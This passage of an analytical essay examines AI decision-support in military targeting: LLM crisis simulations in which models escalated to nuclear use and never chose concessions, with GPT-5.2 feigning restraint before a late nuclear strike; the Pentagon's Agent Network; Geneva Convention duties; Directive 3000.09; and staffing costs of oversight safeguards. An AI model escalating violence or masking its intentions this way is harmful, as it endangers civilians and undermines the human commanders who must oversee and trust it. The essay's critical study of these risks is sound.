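In a future sprint, the air force could measure how the order of options affects crews' choices with little extra effort, by showing different crews the same ten options in different orders. If crews chose a poor plan much more often when it was at the top, the list's overall viability would be a bad guide to the quality of their decisions.

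### Language models in simulated crises

The DASH organisers also watched for hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models in particular can produce. Ohlund said his team saw none in DASH 3. A language model can also write accurate, workable options that all share a bias. Researchers have looked for such a bias by having models play national leaders in a crisis.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested AI models in simplified conflict simulations and found that several tended to escalate. Companies have since replaced those models. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Both summaries come from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026),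 which reports a longer and more elaborate set of games.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model that had chosen the action learned of the change.

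The models chose from a list of 30 actions, running from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the actions without numbers showing how severe each was. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals. That figure is easy to misread as the rate of nuclear use, which was lower but still high:

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
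|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's two cases of all-out war in the last column occurred because the game's accident rule raised less extreme choices to the maximum. Some of Payne's footnotes describe them as the model's own choices. Gemini's single case of all-out war was deliberate.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of choices. Threats did little to restrain opponents, who de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

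Deadlines had the clearest effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it lost all four matches against the other models and reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of games. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and reached tactical nuclear use every time. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign near the end. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces.

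Payne concedes that the study can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the story, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as the survival of a regime. The number of games was also small. The briefings gave one leader a reputation for unpredictability and told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, so a model that acted boldly may have been playing its part well. The games were also contests with a winner, and giving ground brought a player closer to defeat. That could explain much of the reluctance to concede, but it explains less well why a losing model never tried even a token concession to slow its opponent.

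No people played the same games, so the results can't show that the models are more warlike than human leaders would be under the same rules. Payne considers such simulations useful for studying strategy if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning.

Choosing a move in a game is also different from drafting a list for someone else. An officer can tell a model to include a concession or a delay, and the model would presumably do so. But if the same model ranks the list, it could still put the mild options last every time. The effect of deadlines may matter more in practice, because people usually turn to these tools when they are short of time. A military could test for it by giving a model the same crisis with and without a deadline and counting how many of its top three options involve holding back.

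### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a project to bring machine-written options to commanders in the field. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds". Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction. The project builds on work by Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, and the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. MeriTalk adds that people will supervise the agents and that they will do "predictive targeting" as part of their work.

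On formal control, the department said that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promised rigorous testing, but in the announcement it gave no results or criteria for ranking options and did not say whether a list will include the choice to wait.

Agent Network also starts earlier than the DASH tools did. A DASH 2 battle manager received a task and asked the software how to carry it out. Agents that scan continuously can report a development without being asked, so a commander may first learn of it from a message that already contains ways to respond. The Pentagon's planners expect the software's role to grow. In targeting doctrine they revised in April, they envision systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting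 military targets*. They also tell the armed forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Some targeting experts hope more automation would help with that oversight, for instance by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

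## Rules for systems that recommend but do not fire

The laws of war apply to whoever plans or orders an attack, whether an analyst found the target or a program ranked it first. The main duties are in Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary law, which binds every state. UN investigators relied on the duty to verify when they criticised the strike on the school in Minab.

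The rule of proportionality forbids commanders to attack even a military target when they expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers apply the rule by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the reasonable decision as the one a trained and competent commander would reach in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time.

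The standard could excuse a commander whose information came from a misleading screen. Suppose a list shows a warehouse as an arms depot, but the original file, two clicks away, records that families moved in last year. A commander who saw only the list may have judged proportionality reasonably. But opening the file was feasible, so the attack would still breach the duty to verify. If nobody on the targeting staff could open the system holding the file, it would be much harder to say who broke the rule.

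### More information, more targets

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, and Marta Bo, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, think governments have wrongly treated decision-support systems as harmless. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), which uses Israel's reported systems as its case study, they argue that such software now helps to identify, select and nominate targets, and that it can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

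Dorsey's own paper explains how this could happen within the six phases of the targeting cycle: setting objectives, developing and prioritising targets, analysing capabilities, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. An early error may persist even though people tend to assume it does little harm because someone will correct it later. For example, the software's estimate of civilian deaths in the third phase may act as an anchor when the commander decides in the fourth. A commander who would have guessed 15 deaths might start from the software's figure of four and adjust it only to seven. Commanders who repeatedly defer to the software may also lose the skill to make the judgment themselves.

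Some armed forces also use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without asking a higher authority. Dorsey objects that the law requires a judgment about each attack, and a fixed number encourages officers to skip it. Software makes this worse by producing the estimates quickly and in bulk. The cutoffs are older than the current software, and Dorsey presents AI as the next step in a longer trend towards putting numbers on such decisions.

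The weakest part of Dorsey's argument is the claim that algorithms leave no room for uncertainty. Hammond's threat-ranking model for warships can represent an unknown aircraft differently from a harmless one, and its designers can decide whether officers see the difference. Dorsey also relies on general research about cognitive bias, so the effect on proportionality judgments remains a plausible prediction.

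The opposing argument is that better information helps commanders obey the law. Dorsey accepts that these tools can sometimes help prevent violations, and cites a 2023 paper whose title includes "the irresponsibility of not using AI in the military". According to American targeting doctrine quoted by The Straits Times, AI can compare data from several platforms to check whether the data agree.

If this is right, the duty to verify becomes stricter, because what is feasible depends on the tools available. An army could once say it had no time to compare a thousand sites with recent satellite pictures. If software can make those comparisons in minutes, the army has little excuse for skipping them.

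But attacking more targets can cancel the benefit. A staff of 20 working eight-hour days has 96 minutes for each of 100 targets. Suppose software does checking that would take the staff an hour per target, and headquarters responds by attacking 1,000 targets. Each target now gets 9.6 minutes of human work plus the software's check, equivalent to about 70 minutes of the old work, so it gets less scrutiny than before.

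It is debatable whether the attacker can then plead a lack of time. An attacker may be unable to wait if a missile launcher is about to fire. But the duty to verify applies to each attack, so a headquarters that could have struck fewer targets that day has a weak claim that proper checks weren't feasible.

### A directive about weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, governs how the department develops and fields autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the latest edition left the policy's core unchanged. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners want a stronger requirement of meaningful human control.

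The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. This includes weapons that cue the operator to possible targets or prioritise the selected ones, so a ranked display built into a missile battery can fall under the directive. Maven is a separate program. People read its results and then order a strike by other means. IAPS points out that the directive doesn't cover such software, even when it recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The same ranking formula could therefore face a weapons review when it is built into a missile battery but not when it is used in Maven.

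The directive excludes these systems because a person stands between the recommendation and the strike. IAPS considers this reasoning flawed and wants the directive to cover decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes that the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions. Wood and colleagues object to rules about "AI" in general and want regulators to name the type of system and its use.

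A rule could apply whenever software recommends a person or place for attack, whatever else the program does and whether or not it is connected to a launcher. This would avoid the wasted effort of reviewing the whole program as a weapon when it may also do work such as planning fuel deliveries.

### The doctrine and the 90 days

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, the revised doctrine envisions AI initiating actions under human monitoring, a departure from current practice, in which people initiate them. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

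"Monitoring" could describe two different arrangements. In one, the software opens a target file by itself and waits for approval. In the other, it carries on unless somebody objects, as Patriot did in automatic mode. The reported passages don't make clear which is meant.

The doctrine also cautions that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Joint Staff spokesperson described the AI chapter and a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm as key updates, the product of several years' work. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official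 was describing today's systems and the doctrine is describing future ones.

The missing guidelines could have come in an update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. By early December the Pentagon was not known to have issued the update, although it could have done so without publishing it, as it did with the doctrine.

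An update might have left out recommendation software anyway, since the memorandum doesn't mention decision-support tools. But some of its other orders are broad enough to cover them. It calls for a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, and for standard testing methods and a training curriculum within 120. It also requires all AI these agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. For a program like Maven, the testing methods could matter more than a new definition of an autonomous weapon.

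The Government Accountability Office's October audit suggests that general principles have limited effect. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the audit's director, Alissa Czyz, distinguished that memo from a binding department instruction. According to UA.News' *GAO*, the council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from the end of 2024 until August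 2025 and still has no charter.

The department is focusing more on drones. On 30 November, the leaders of its project to create an Autonomous Warfare Command set the command's start date as 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They describe its mission in terms of unmanned systems and don't mention software that recommends targets to people.

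### International talks

The main treaty talks have a similar gap. Since 2013, states meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed only lethal autonomous weapons. Dorsey quotes a working definition from November 2024 that covers weapons able to "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. A program that selects a target but leaves the engagement to a person falls outside that definition.

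Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that in September 2026 the states agreed on the basic elements of a definition and scheduled a review conference for 16 to 20 November to consider the next steps. The article also describes a Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July. Operators reportedly directed it to the station, and its software then picked the object to hit, probably some propane tanks. The drone raises the question of autonomy because no person chose the final target. A system that lists thousands of people for an officer to approve in seconds would not count as an autonomous weapon by that test, although its software may have done more than the drone's to decide who dies.

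Two wider efforts do cover decision support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, a subject broad enough to include decision support. Dorsey, Bo and two colleagues contributed a submission to the consultation that followed in 2025. In May 2025 the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up, published Dorsey's paper in a series of expert notes. Neither the resolution nor the notes legally require states to change how they use these systems.

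### What the safeguards would cost

IAPS wants the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement, have people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, keep logs and require legal reviews. It doesn't estimate how many staff this would take. If people reviewed each target at four stages and spent ten minutes on each review, 1,000 targets would take about 667 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 83 people.

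For all six safeguards, the table assumes 1,000 recommendations a day and, unless it gives another figure, ten minutes to examine one item.

| Safeguard | Problem it should counter | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Marking entries with old or uncertain evidence | A list makes weak and strong entries look alike | 25 hours, if 15% of entries get a mark and a check |
| A human assessment before the score appears | People defer to the software or anchor on its estimate | 167 hours |
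| Checking 300 items that the system ranked low | Nobody sees what the system missed | 50 hours |
| A minimum review of 30 minutes | People approve targets without examining them | 500 hours |
| Logging every decision and the reason | Nobody knows whether people reject the right items | 17 hours, at one minute each |
| Legal review of the system | Its design or settings lead to unlawful attacks | None per target, but days or weeks before use |

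Laboratory experiments provide evidence relevant to the rules on marking weak entries, assessing an item before seeing its score, and review times. The other three rules rest mostly on reasoning.

A general warning about uncertainty does little. The students in the toy-block experiment had one and still did badly when the arrows were wrong, but a picture of the target helped. People seem to need something specific to check against, such as a reference image or the date when someone last confirmed a label. Showing a date takes almost no time, and most of the 25 hours would go on following up the marks. Staff could still start to assume that an unmarked entry is safe, so a mark for old evidence needs to appear automatically, whether or not the software detects a problem.

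An assessment made before the score appears can't be anchored on it, which addresses Dorsey's concern about casualty estimates. But people may still change their assessment to match the score once they see it, as participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments usually did when the robot disagreed with them.

The first judgment is more useful if someone records it and another person examines the disagreements. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 recommendations are right, and an analyst who can't see the scores judges 80% of cases correctly, with errors unrelated to the software's. The analyst rejects 80 of the 100 bad recommendations and 180 of the good ones. Reviewing these 260 cases for half an hour each would take a second analyst 130 hours. Both rounds would take 297 hours, compared with 500 for spending half an hour on every recommendation, and 80% of the software's errors would get a close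 look.

If the analyst knows that every item in the queue came from the software, being in the queue is itself a recommendation, even when the score is hidden. Mixing in some unlabelled items that the system ranked low would remove that clue. It would also help to find missed targets, though slowly. In the earlier example of a detector that leaves ten real targets among 9,712 unflagged objects, a random sample of 300 has only a 27% chance of containing any of them. If the sample contained none, the rest could still plausibly contain as many as 97. Over 30 days, daily samples of that size would cover 9,000 objects and probably turn up about nine missed targets, enough to suggest what kinds of object the detector misses.

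If most missed targets score just below the threshold, a unit could find more of them by sampling there. Sampling only there would overlook any type of launcher that the detector always scores very low, so some of the sample should still be random.

Minimum review times work only if reviewers have something to examine. The students took longer when a cue was wrong and usually chose the wrong block anyway. Waiting would probably have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, though, because the aircraft's path was about to change. A minimum is also impractical for air defence, where a cruise missile may arrive in about a minute.

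For planned strikes, a minimum review time would mainly limit how many targets headquarters can approve. With a 30-minute minimum, 20 people working eight hours can approve at most 20 × 480 / 30 = 320 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 must find 63 people or wait. This rule prevents headquarters from turning saved time into more targets more directly than the other checks do, so it is the hardest one to persuade a military to accept when it bought the software for speed.

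Logs take little work but are easy to misread, because a count of rejections doesn't show whether a unit rejected the right items. To learn which recommendations were right, reviewers must investigate strikes afterwards and follow up some rejected targets, which would take far longer than the 17 hours in the table. IAPS also wants to preserve the written reasoning of AI models. That would help reviewers only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and IAPS separately asks for reasoning records that do.

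A log should require a reason for approvals as well as rejections. Otherwise refusing a target takes more work than accepting it. A memo Hegseth signed in September has this imbalance, though it covers requests to use counter-drone equipment rather than individual targets. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

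Under the same memo, lawyers have ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the information they need. Systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, are exempt from extensive review. If officials applied that distinction to targeting software, a program that only recommends could avoid a full review because it doesn't fire anything. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so these terms may have changed.

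Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states that are party to it to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and IAPS wants the Pentagon to treat decision support as a means or method. A ranking program is rarely unlawful in itself, and much depends on settings that officers can change in an afternoon. A lawyer's approval of a system with a threshold of 80 and a half-hour check does not cover the same system with a threshold of 70 and a 20-second check. A review would therefore need to set the lowest permitted threshold and the shortest permitted check, and its approval would need to lapse if anyone changed those limits or replaced the model. Such limits would have applied to Lavender, because officers said the army lowered its threshold when it ran short of targets.
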